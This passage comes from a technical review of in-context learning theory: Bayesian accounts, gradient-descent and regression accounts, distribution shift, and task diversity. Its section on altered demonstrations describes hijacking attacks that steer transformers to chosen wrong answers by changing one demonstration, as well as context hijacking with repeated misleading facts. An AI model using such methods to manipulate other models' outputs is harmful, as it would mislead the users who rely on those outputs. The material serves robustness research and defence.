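If another concept is too similar to θ* to meet the condition, the model may never identify θ*. But similar concepts also give similar answers, and Xie and colleagues show that the bound on the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of each example. Longer examples help because they add evidence without increasing the errors at the joins between examples.

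### Experiments with GINC

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small artificial dataset of 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total. They generated the documents using five hidden Markov models, one per concept. They then trained transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text in sequence) on the documents and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples.

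Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. Adding examples did not help when the training data contained only one concept or random transitions between tokens. In-context learning also failed on five new concepts that were absent from pretraining. By contrast, some transformers trained on many regression tasks outperform the corresponding Bayesian predictor on new tasks (see the section on the variety of training tasks).

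The results also give reason to doubt the assumption of an exact fit. The table shows models trained on documents with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and tested with 64 examples of 10 tokens each.

| Model | Loss on held-out documents | In-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2 ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2 ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7 ± 3.4 |
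| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8 ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues stress that the 16-layer transformer outperformed the 12-layer one at the same loss, though the intervals overlap. The LSTM is a clearer case because it predicted documents slightly worse than the larger transformers but was at least 11 points more accurate on prompts. One reason may be that prompts are so improbable as documents that the loss hardly reflects how a model handles them. If so, two models can fit the pretraining data equally well and still respond differently to a prompt.

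### What the theory explains

According to the theory, format affects performance because a separator or layout that is unusual, or typical of another kind of document, weakens the evidence for the right task. Predicting which of two formats will work better would require knowing how probable each one is under every concept in the pretraining text, which nobody can calculate for a real language model. The theorem also implies that, if its condition holds, format effects should disappear with enough demonstrations. Sclar and colleagues still found them with five demonstrations, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the number of demonstrations grows without bound.

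The inference account can also explain why random labels often do little harm. Every token in a demonstration is evidence about the task, and in a labelled film review nearly all the tokens belong to the review. A few reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" point to sentiment classification even if some of the labels are wrong. Stanford AI Lab makes this connection in a blog post that combines the theory with the random-label experiments of Min and colleagues. This explanation matches what Mao and colleagues call skill recognition.

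The theorem does not cover random labels, because it assumes that the correct concept generated the whole demonstration, including its label. If pretraining contained documents with meaningless labels, an exact Bayesian predictor might eventually classify the prompt as one of them.

In this account, zero-shot prompting can beat few-shot prompting because the first examples add a distracting structure before they add much evidence. In a version of GINC with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy fell with the first examples but could recover with more. Xie and colleagues offer the distracting structure as a hypothesis for the drop and note that GPT-3 showed a similar pattern on LAMBADA.

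### Order and exchangeability

When Xie and colleagues put sets of four GINC examples into all 24 orders, accuracy varied by 10–40% between orders of the same set, which their theorem does not predict.

The variation with example order has two possible explanations. The experiment used a 4-layer transformer, which fits the documents worst of the models in the table, and this poor fit may cause the variation. Even an exact predictor could be sensitive to order here, because a hidden Markov model treats the prompt as one continuous document, in which the state at the end of one example affects the start of the next.

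For most classification prompts, though, the demonstrations are a random sample and their order carries no information. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, meaning that every ordering has the same probability. A Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data multiplies the probabilities of the examples under each task, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. In the worked example, the probability of task B reaches 0.88 whichever demonstration comes last.

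Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, any model that treats a sequence as exchangeable makes the same predictions as some Bayesian model in which the examples are independent given a hidden parameter. The order effects that Lu and colleagues found in GPT-3 therefore rule out exact Bayesian prediction of exchangeable examples, but how far language models depart from it remains open.

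### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that does not involve reordering the prompt. It relies on the martingale property,

p(Z_{n+1} = z | z_1, …, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | z_1, …, z_n).

In words, given the same n observations, the prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one.

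A coin example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose 7 of 10 flips came up heads and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The Bayesian probability that the next flip is heads is then (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.667. If the predictor generates an imaginary eleventh flip, the estimate rises to 9/13 = 0.692 with probability 0.667, when the flip is heads, and otherwise falls to 8/13 = 0.615. The weighted average of these two estimates is still 0.667, because imaginary data contain no new information.

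Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. In the coin-flip experiments, they gave each model 50 flips, had it generate 25 or 100 more, repeated this many times, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference model. Most models stayed within the reference's 95% interval when they generated 25 flips, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more frequent with 100 generated flips.

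When given numbers from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from what Bayesian inference predicts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on invented patient records that stated in words whether each person had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than they look because, as the paper notes, the model can go wrong at every step. If the probability of this is p per step, the probability of going wrong at least once in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.01, that is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100. A few-shot classifier makes only one prediction per prompt, so its risk does not build up in this way. But the failures on normally distributed numbers and patient records occurred with only 50 and 40 generated items,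 respectively, so very long sequences cannot be the whole explanation.

Long sequences matter more when a model fills in missing data. Falck and colleagues give the example of a company that observes half the patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to generate data for the rest. If the predictions drift, the drug's estimated benefit can depend on how many patients the model has generated and in what order.

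Even networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions may not satisfy the martingale property exactly. *Position* (2025) tested one such class, prior-fitted networks, and found that their predictions became slightly more certain over the first few generated samples, which violates the property, and then stabilised. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) takes Bayesian behaviour as a working assumption and tries to preserve it by varying the order of the examples and filtering out generated data that violate it.

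### How large the departures are

A direct reply came from Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and ask how much this costs in log loss, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to what actually happens. If b is the Bayesian prediction and q_g is the model's prediction with the examples in order g, then

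average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J,

where q̄ is the model's prediction averaged over all orders. KL(b ‖ q_g) is the extra loss from using the model with order g in place of the Bayesian predictor. J is the part of the loss that comes from using a single arbitrary order, and it is zero only if order has no effect.

With 256 observations in the prompt, the extra loss for binary sequences was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B, including a small correction that prevents any outcome from having a probability near zero. With so much data, simple counting gives almost the same predictions as Bayesian inference, so small samples are better for distinguishing the two. In small samples, the models' order-averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to raw frequencies. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because after one observation raw frequencies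 give every other outcome a probability of zero. Adding one to each count before computing frequencies predicted the models' output about as well as the Bayesian reference, but that rule is itself Bayesian, with a different prior.

A model with low log loss can still change its answer when the examples are reordered. Suppose the Bayesian probability of "positive" is 0.50, and the model gives 0.55 with one order and 0.45 with another. Its expected log loss is only 0.007 bits higher than that of the Bayesian prediction, yet its answer changes. A model can therefore be nearly Bayesian by the standard of Chlon and colleagues and still be sensitive to order on close questions. On MMLU with eight demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B's probability for the correct answer had an average standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across orders, and its answer usually stayed the same.

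Chlon and colleagues trace order effects to positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer where each token is in the text. When they restarted the position numbers at each demonstration, the variance between orders in a Bayesian prediction task fell to about a twentieth of its original value, while the loss rose slightly. In small transformers trained from scratch, removing the encoding necessarily eliminated order effects, because the rest of the network ignored order by design. With the encoding, the variance in these small models was at most about a millionth, compared with about five thousandths in Qwen2.5-7B. Positional encoding may therefore be necessary for order effects without explaining why they are so large in pretrained models.

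### Coin flips in current language models

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) directly compared how models update their predictions of coin flips with Bayes' rule. Every model began with a bias towards heads. Models without instruction tuning largely ignored a statement of the coin's bias and gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Flips in the prompt had more influence. Three flips improved the predictions significantly, though 100 were not enough for a perfect match.

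Gupta and colleagues tested how the models weighted old and new flips, using sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They fitted a Bayesian rule that multiplies its counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip. A standard Bayesian predictor has γ = 1 and weights all flips equally. With a lower γ, the total weight of past flips levels off at 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of memory.

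| Model | Best-fitting γ | Memory in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations from Bayesian behaviour to poor priors and describe the discounting as slight, but a memory of two flips implies heavy discounting. It would also produce the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. However, some forgetting is sensible when the coin can change, and a Bayesian predictor that allowed for this would also favour recent flips. Fitting γ to sequences from an unchanging coin would distinguish the two explanations.

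Larger models do not necessarily come closer to Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, by showing them 100 coin flips one at a time. The smaller models' probabilities often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but their probabilities frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. The smaller models' results also depended on whether the flips arrived in separate messages or in a single prompt.

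Samanta and colleagues then tested separately whether models could infer a hidden cause and whether they could use it. The models were given a user's film ratings and had to infer which of four types the user belonged to, then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Some gap from the Bayesian reference was inevitable because it used the full distribution of each type's ratings, while the models were given only averages. Still, the theory of Xie and colleagues treats the two steps as one calculation, so a model that gets the type right and the rating wrong departs from that theory.

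### A proof of adaptivity and robustness

Ma, Wang and Samworth proved in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (October 2025) that Bayesian inference of this kind can handle tasks of unknown difficulty and some distribution shift. In their regression tasks, the model predicts a number from an input and n noisy examples. Pretraining mixes functions of different smoothness. Smoother functions change more gradually, so a few examples reveal more about them.

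The proof compares the transformer with the Bayesian predictor for the pretraining mix π. If the test tasks come from another mix μ, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most

4R √((χ²(μ, π) + 1) × E) + 2B.

R bounds the size of the function's values, and E is how much worse the transformer does than the Bayesian predictor on the pretraining tasks. B is the Bayesian predictor's average squared error on the test tasks, and χ²(μ, π) measures how far the mix of tasks has shifted.

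Only the first term contains the size of the shift. If all the test tasks are typical examples of a type that made up a tenth of pretraining, χ² + 1 is 10 and its square root is 3.2. If the type made up a thousandth of pretraining, the square root is 32. In both cases a small enough E compensates, and Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with enough pretraining data can make E as small as desired. For a type that never occurred in pretraining, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

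This leaves the Bayesian predictor's own error. For a function with smoothness β and d input variables, it shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

With five inputs, ten times as many examples reduce this bound to 36% of its previous value if β = 2 and to 24% if β = 4. The predictor achieves the faster rate on smoother functions without information about how smooth they are. If the output depends on only r combinations of the inputs, r replaces d, and with r = 1 and β = 2 the same increase in examples reduces the bound to 16%. Even a method designed with knowledge of the test mix cannot achieve a better rate on these tasks, provided that the factor by which any task becomes more common is bounded.

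The theorem guarantees a narrower kind of robustness than the title suggests. The distribution of inputs must stay the same in pretraining and testing, and every test function must be one that pretraining could have produced. Only the frequencies of the functions change. The theorem therefore does not cover a move from film reviews to kettle reviews, where the inputs change, or a labelling rule that is new to the model. It also assumes that the examples are independent and that training finds the best possible weights, and it does not specify how large the model or the dataset must be.

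In a simulation, Ma and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer on such functions and gave it 30 examples of each new function. Its error was lower for smoother functions. The error changed little when the researchers drew some of the numbers that define each function from between 0 and 1, instead of the pretraining range of −1 to 1.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) proves a theorem about changes in the inputs. It splits the error into the gap between the transformer and the Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty that even the Bayesian predictor has about the task. Uncertainty about the type of task vanishes exponentially fast as examples accumulate, much as each demonstration in the worked example cut the odds of task A by a constant factor. A shift in the inputs adds a penalty only to the gap, in proportion to the distance between the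 old and new input distributions.

Wakayama and Suzuki obtain these results with a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, so its predictions do not depend on the order of the examples. The same is true of the Bayesian predictor when the examples are exchangeable. The theorem therefore cannot account for the order effects in real language models.

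## In-context learning explained as a learned regression algorithm

The Bayesian account describes what an ideal predictor would answer, but not how a network could calculate that answer. To find the calculation, other researchers study how networks fit a linear rule to numerical examples, because this task is simple enough to analyse in full.

### A transformer trained only on regression

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer from scratch on prompts made only of numbers. Each prompt was a sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, ending with a test input x_query. Every x was a list of 20 numbers, and its label was y = w · x, the sum of those numbers after each was multiplied by the matching coefficient in a list w. Both x and w came from a standard normal distribution, with a new w for each prompt. The transformer had 12 layers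 and 9.5 million weights, and it learned to predict each y from the pairs before it.

Twenty examples determine 20 coefficients exactly, so least squares, the standard method of choosing the coefficients that minimise the squared errors, then makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

The transformer must have learned a procedure that works for new coefficients, because memorization cannot explain this accuracy. It was trained on 32 million lists of coefficients, but using the best match among them would still leave an error of about 0.2. The procedure also handled some prompts unlike those in training, such as ones with noisy labels or with a test input from a different region than the demonstrations. Larger transformers often did much better under such shifts, even when their error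 on prompts like those in training was only slightly lower.

Garg and colleagues got similar results with more complicated rules. After training on decision trees, a transformer could learn an unseen tree from 100 examples in the prompt better than standard tree-fitting algorithms could.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that the learned procedure is gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. It starts from a guess and repeatedly moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For N demonstrations, the squared error is

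L(w) = (1/2N) Σ_i (w · x_i − y_i)².

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives w = (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_i. The prediction for the test input is then

ŷ = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_query).

An attention layer can compute this sum without any change to its weights. Attention gives each demonstration a score for how well it matches the test input, then adds up information from the demonstrations in proportion to their scores. If the score is x_i · x_query and the information is the label y_i, the output equals the result of one gradient step. Standard attention first applies the softmax function to the scores, which makes them positive and rescales them to add up to 1. Linear attention omits the softmax, so it matches gradient descent exactly.

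Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems and found that it had identical error to one gradient step with a well-chosen step size, and almost the same predictions. Akyürek and colleagues reached a related result at about the same time, using several layers to carry out one step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention cannot do better than one such step.

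Real language models have many layers and use softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and said gradient descent may be one of many methods behind it.

### The predictor that training finds

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved which predictor a single layer of linear attention learns. Let Λ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which lists their variances and how they vary together. If each training prompt has N demonstrations and the test prompt has M, the trained layer predicts

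ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ ((1/M) Σ_i y_i x_i),

where Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (1/N) tr(Λ) I.

Here tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances and I is the identity matrix. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs with mean zero and the same Λ in every training prompt, coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, and noiseless labels. It also assumes squared loss, unlimited training prompts, suitable starting weights, and training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

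Least squares uses almost the same formula:

ŷ = x_queryᵀ ((1/M) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹ ((1/M) Σ_i y_i x_i).

The trained layer and least squares use different matrices. Least squares estimates the covariance from the inputs in the prompt, while the trained layer uses Γ, which was fixed in its weights during training. If both N and M are large and the inputs still have covariance Λ, the two matrices are nearly equal and so are the predictions.

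The layer is much less accurate with shorter prompts. For 20 independent inputs of variance 1 and 40 demonstrations in both training and testing, Γ is 1.525 times the identity matrix, and the expected error is 0.34 on the scale used above. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.0006 with the same number of inputs and demonstrations, so it must do far more than one gradient step.

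### Which shifts the linear layer tolerates

The effect of a shift is easiest to see with one input variable and long prompts, where Γ is the variance of the training inputs. Suppose this variance was 1 and the rule in the test prompt is y = 3x. In one test prompt, half the demonstrations have x = 1 and half have x = −1, so the variance is 1. In another, half have x = 2 and half have x = −2, so the variance is 4.

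| | Demonstrations at ±1 | Demonstrations at ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of x times y | 3 | 12 |
| Variance observed in the prompt | 1 | 4 |
| Slope from least squares | 3/1 = 3 | 12/4 = 3 |
| Slope from the trained layer | 3/1 = 3 | 12/1 = 12 |
| Trained layer's prediction for x = 2 (correct answer: 6) | 6 | 24 |

With demonstrations of variance 4, the layer predicts four times the right value because it still divides by the training variance. Multiplying all the inputs by c makes the prediction off by a factor of c². This covariate shift between pretraining and the prompt causes errors even though the demonstrations match the test input and contain all the information needed to find the rule.

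Changing only the test input does not reduce accuracy if the prompt is long. With demonstrations at ±1, the layer finds the right slope and correctly predicts 30 for x = 10. A short prompt can be a problem if the inputs have several dimensions, because the demonstrations may contain no information about the direction in which the test input lies. If the test input is at right angles to all the demonstration inputs, the layer predicts zero.

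The layer also tolerates task shifts. With long prompts, its prediction approaches that of the best straight-line fit even when the coefficients are much larger than any that were likely in training, or when the labels are noisy or follow a curve. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/M, except for a term of order 1/N² that extra demonstrations at test time cannot remove.

### Varied training inputs and larger transformers

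Zhang and colleagues showed that training a single linear layer on inputs with many different variances does not fix the problem. They considered training prompts whose variances came from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With long prompts, the layer's predictions on new prompts of the same kind averaged a third of the right value. The layer can store only one multiplier for each input, and here that multiplier is 1/3, which is correct only for inputs with a variance of 3.

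Larger nonlinear transformers did better. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional problems with either fixed or varied variances. The models trained on fixed variances handled varied ones that were not too large, but failed when the researchers multiplied the variances by 4 or 9. Training on varied variances helped, but even those models did not match least squares at a factor of 9.

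The error also jumped when a test prompt was longer than any training prompt. Zhang and colleagues suspect the positional encoding, because training did not cover the later positions.

*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) compared transformers with a simpler network that treats the demonstrations as an unordered set. The transformers performed better under mild shifts, but severe shifts weakened in-context learning in both. Depth and nonlinearity therefore seem to widen the range of inputs a model can handle, but they don't give it a method that, like least squares, works at any scale.

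### Adjusting the attention temperature

If the scale of the inputs causes the error, correcting the scale might remove it without retraining. Standard attention divides its scores by an attention temperature before applying softmax, and a higher temperature spreads attention more evenly over the prompt. This is different from the temperature that controls randomness when a model generates text. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derived the best attention temperature for a simplified form of softmax attention.

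Suppose that the model trained on inputs and coefficients of variance 1. At test time, the d inputs have variance a, the coefficients have variance b and the label noise has variance σ². For a prompt of length l, the best temperature is approximately

τ = a + (1/l)(σ²/b + ad).

For prompts much longer than the number of inputs, τ approaches a. In the example with demonstrations at ±2, the temperature is then 4, which corrects the prediction from 24 to 6. Noise also requires a higher temperature, but only in short prompts, where there are few labels to average.

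The correction works this well because every input has changed by the same factor. If instead one input's variance rises from 1 to 4 while another's stays at 1, Demir and Doğan's general formula gives a temperature of about 3.8 for long prompts. This brings the slope for the first input within 5% of the right value but shrinks the slope for the second to about a quarter of what it should be. A single temperature cannot correct both slopes, though the total error is still far lower than without the adjustment.

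The derivation assumes normally distributed inputs, coefficients and noise, a single attention layer without the usual feed-forward network, and prompts whose length grows with the number of inputs. Demir and Doğan set the layer's weights using a formula that imitates the best linear predictor, rather than by training. Their form of attention keeps softmax's normalisation, so it tolerates a change in the average input, unlike linear attention.

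Adjusting the temperature improved Llama2-7B's accuracy on science questions when some labels in the demonstrations were replaced with wrong but related ones. The best temperature rose with the share of wrong labels, as the theory predicts for noise. This experiment changed the labels and not the inputs, so it does not show whether the method can repair a covariate shift in a language model.

### Altered demonstrations

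*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studied hijacking attacks, in which someone alters demonstrations to make the model give a particular wrong answer. Unlike the shifts discussed so far, these changes are designed to do damage. The experiments used 20 inputs and 40 demonstrations.

They proved that changing one demonstration is enough to control the prediction of a linear layer trained as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. The prediction is a sum with one term per demonstration, so a single extreme term can move it to any value. In the one-input example with 40 demonstrations at ±1, replacing one of them with x = 1 and y = −237 changes the estimated slope from 3 to −3. Least squares would give the same wrong slope, because it does not discard outliers either.

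Transformers with the GPT-2 architecture were also vulnerable. When Anwar and colleagues designed attacks specifically for these models, they could usually bring the prediction close to the target by changing the input of one demonstration. Attacks that changed only labels generally had to change several of them. Longer prompts helped when the number of altered demonstrations was fixed, but not when the proportion was fixed.

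The attacks derived for the linear layer raised the larger models' error but did not steer their predictions to the chosen answer, whatever the number of layers. If these models carried out one gradient step, the same altered demonstration should have produced the same wrong answer as in the linear layer. This is good evidence against one-step gradient descent in GPT-2-style models, and it agrees with their much lower error on ordinary prompts. It does not rule out several steps, since an attack calculated for one step would also miss its target in a model that took ten.

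The larger models also don't seem to carry out exact least squares. When attacks designed for the transformers were applied to least squares, its predictions clearly differed from theirs, especially when the target was far from the right answer. Attacks also transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Anwar and colleagues suggest that such models may learn different algorithms despite performing equally well on ordinary prompts, but acknowledge that the test compares only outputs and could reflect different versions of one algorithm.

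### Does depth help?

Anwar and colleagues found no consistent gain in robustness from adding layers. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that deeper models were more robust, but to a milder kind of interference, in which the misleading examples are true. The smallest GPT-2 model correctly names tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport, but answers "basketball" after reading twice that he is not good at basketball. It took eight repetitions to mislead the 24-layer model and eleven to mislead the 36-layer one.

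Li and colleagues analysed linear transformers that classify inputs as +1 or −1. Misleading examples in the prompt lie almost on the boundary between the classes, close to the test input but with the opposite label. In their model, L layers perform L gradient steps, starting from what the network learned in training. A deeper network takes smaller steps, so the misleading examples pull it less far from what it learned.

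The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. Li and colleagues repeat one correct example, whereas Anwar and colleagues search for the most damaging change to each model and allow false labels. The GPT-2 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper versions are also wider and have more weights.

### Training against attacks

Anwar and colleagues defended models by exposing them to attacks, either from the start of training or in a shorter phase after ordinary training. The shorter phase worked about as well. Training with three altered demonstrations also protected models against attacks that altered seven. Protection against altered inputs slightly reduced accuracy on clean prompts, and protection against altered labels reduced it somewhat more.

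*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) considers attacks on the test input instead. The demonstrations are clean, and the adversary can move the test input by a limited distance. Each task is to classify inputs as +1 or −1. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ and average μ or −μ, depending on the class. These distributions are the same in every task except for a random rotation.

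On clean inputs, the best classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ. Under attack, the best weights are (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ, where κ grows with how far the adversary can move the input. Suppose one feature has mean 2 and variance 4, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01.

| | Feature with mean 2 | Feature with mean 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for clean inputs (κ = 0) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.2/0.01 = 20 |
| Weight under attack (κ = 1) | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.2/1.01 = 0.20 |

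The feature with mean 0.2 is a precise indicator of the label on clean inputs, but an adversary can cancel it by moving the input by 0.2. The classifier for attacked inputs therefore relies more on the other feature. In this example, κ = 1 is the right value for an adversary who can move the input by about 0.45.

Kumano proved that a linear transformer trained on attacked test inputs learns to apply the robust weights to new tasks. Its error under attack exceeds the lowest possible by an amount of order 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks and N the number of demonstrations. With ordinary training, a gap remains even if T and N are infinite, except in special cases, such as when all features have the same variance.

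The theorem assumes linear attention and at least as many layers as the problem has relevant distinct variances. It also requires a smooth convex loss, an attack too weak to cancel the average μ, and training that finds the best weights within a fixed size limit. Kumano's proof that gradient flow finds suitable weights covers only a two-layer version in which most of the weights are fixed.

In this setting, adversarial training can also lower accuracy on clean inputs, no matter how much data there is. A robust prediction can need a number of demonstrations that grows with the square root of the number of features, while an ordinary prediction needs only one to come equally close to the lowest possible error.

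Six-layer softmax transformers showed the same trade-off on image classes absent from training. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points. Robustness can therefore carry over to new tasks through clean demonstrations, at least in small models.

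### Capacity and provable robustness

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, link robustness to a model's capacity, which they measure by the attention head dimension m, the length of the vectors that an attention head compares. They allow the distribution of tasks to shift by up to ρ in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the coefficients have to move on average. With d inputs and N demonstrations, their bound is

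worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a remainder of order 1/N,

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. If the term with m dominates, the shift that a model can tolerate for a given increase in error grows with √m, so a head four times as large doubles it. The other main term does not contain m. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the shift that the bound allows therefore levels off as the head grows.

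The result assumes one layer of linear attention with several heads, no positional encoding and no feed-forward network. It also assumes that the noise and coefficients are normally distributed and that the inputs are standard normal in both training and testing, so it does not cover the covariate shift under which the linear layer failed.

The bound also assumes that the trained model performs exact ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero:

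ŷ = x_queryᵀ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

X contains the inputs in the prompt, y their labels, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The ridge formula conflicts with the theorem of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, whose single trained layer uses a fixed matrix instead of one calculated from the prompt. The formula also does not contain m, so two models that computed it exactly would be equally robust whatever their size. The factor √(d/m) comes from a separate assumption about how sensitivity changes with capacity. A version of the derivation has been checked in the proof assistant Lean, starting from stated axioms, but the check does not show that the assumptions hold for a trained transformer.

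*Bigger Is Safer* also tests 21 language models with up to 7 billion weights by flipping some of the labels in the demonstrations. The table shows the largest share of flipped labels at which the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models stayed above 70% accuracy in classifying requests as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Head dimension | Layers | Four demonstrations | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
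| 0.5 billion | 64 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Doubling the head dimension should raise the tolerable shift by 41%, but going from the smallest model to the next raised it by 8% with four demonstrations and 16% with eight. With eight demonstrations, the largest model did worse than the one with 1.5 billion weights. It is also unclear how the test produced values above 0.5, because the described range of flips stops there.

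Across all 21 models, the tolerable share correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on clean prompts. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because a model that starts at 98% has further to fall before it reaches 70%. The experiments are compatible with larger models being more robust to some flipped labels, but they give little support to the square-root law.

### What carries over to language models

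The regression account stops matching language models when the labels are random. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, the average of y_i x_i tends to zero, and a trained linear layer predicts zero for every test input. Language models lost only a few points with random labels in the tests by Min and colleagues, because they could rely on what "positive" and "negative" mean. A transformer trained only on regression doesn't have this knowledge, so its task is closer to Wei and colleagues' tests with "foo" and "bar" as labels.

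The claim that a changed test input does no harm is also hard to transfer to text. In the regression problems, one linear rule holds for every input, so a model that has estimated the slope from inputs near zero can apply it to any other input. In text, a cue such as "unpredictable" can change its meaning from one domain to another, which fits the losses Hatanpää and colleagues measured.

The account does not explain sensitivity to rewording, because its prompts contain no words. It also does not explain order effects, because the linear layer sums the demonstrations, which gives the same result in any order.

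The effect of unfamiliar inputs is more likely to transfer. A trained layer can store facts about its pretraining inputs in its weights and keep using those facts when the prompt contains different inputs. Qwen-2.5-7B's poor results with rare symbols in the grammar tests by Ghosh and colleagues fit this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that a model gets little training in how to represent rare tokens.

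## How the variety of training tasks determines success on new tasks

Most of the regression models in the previous section were trained on prompts that each used new coefficients, so the number of training tasks was practically unlimited. A model trained on only a fixed set of tasks can do well on them either by recalling the training task that best fits the prompt or by applying a general method, such as least squares, that works for any coefficients.

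Suppose a model has trained on only two rules, y = x and y = 3x, and the demonstrations in its prompt follow y = 5x. A model that recalls training tasks estimates a slope of 3 after one demonstration at x = 1, and further demonstrations do not change its estimate. Ridge regression, which pulls its estimates towards zero, gives 4.0 after one such demonstration and 4.9 after ten, assuming a noise variance of 0.25. On the two training rules, however, recall is more accurate because it only has to choose between two slopes.

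### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks, M, up to about a million. Each task was a list of eight coefficients from a normal distribution, and each prompt held up to 16 noisy examples. They compared their transformers with ridge regression and with the exact form of recall, which estimates the coefficients as

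ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, where p_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ²).

Here w_i is the i-th training task, p_i is its posterior probability and σ² is the noise variance. This is the Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the M training tasks, and no method does better on those tasks. On new tasks from the same normal distribution, ridge regression is the best method.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recall predictor, accurate on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions approached those of ridge regression, and it needed far fewer tasks to get close than the recall predictor did. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression even on tasks midway between two training tasks, where the recall predictor still failed.

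To locate the change more precisely, Raventós and colleagues kept M fixed and gave the model more prompts per task. The extra repetition encouraged recall up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, although recall would have given a lower training error.

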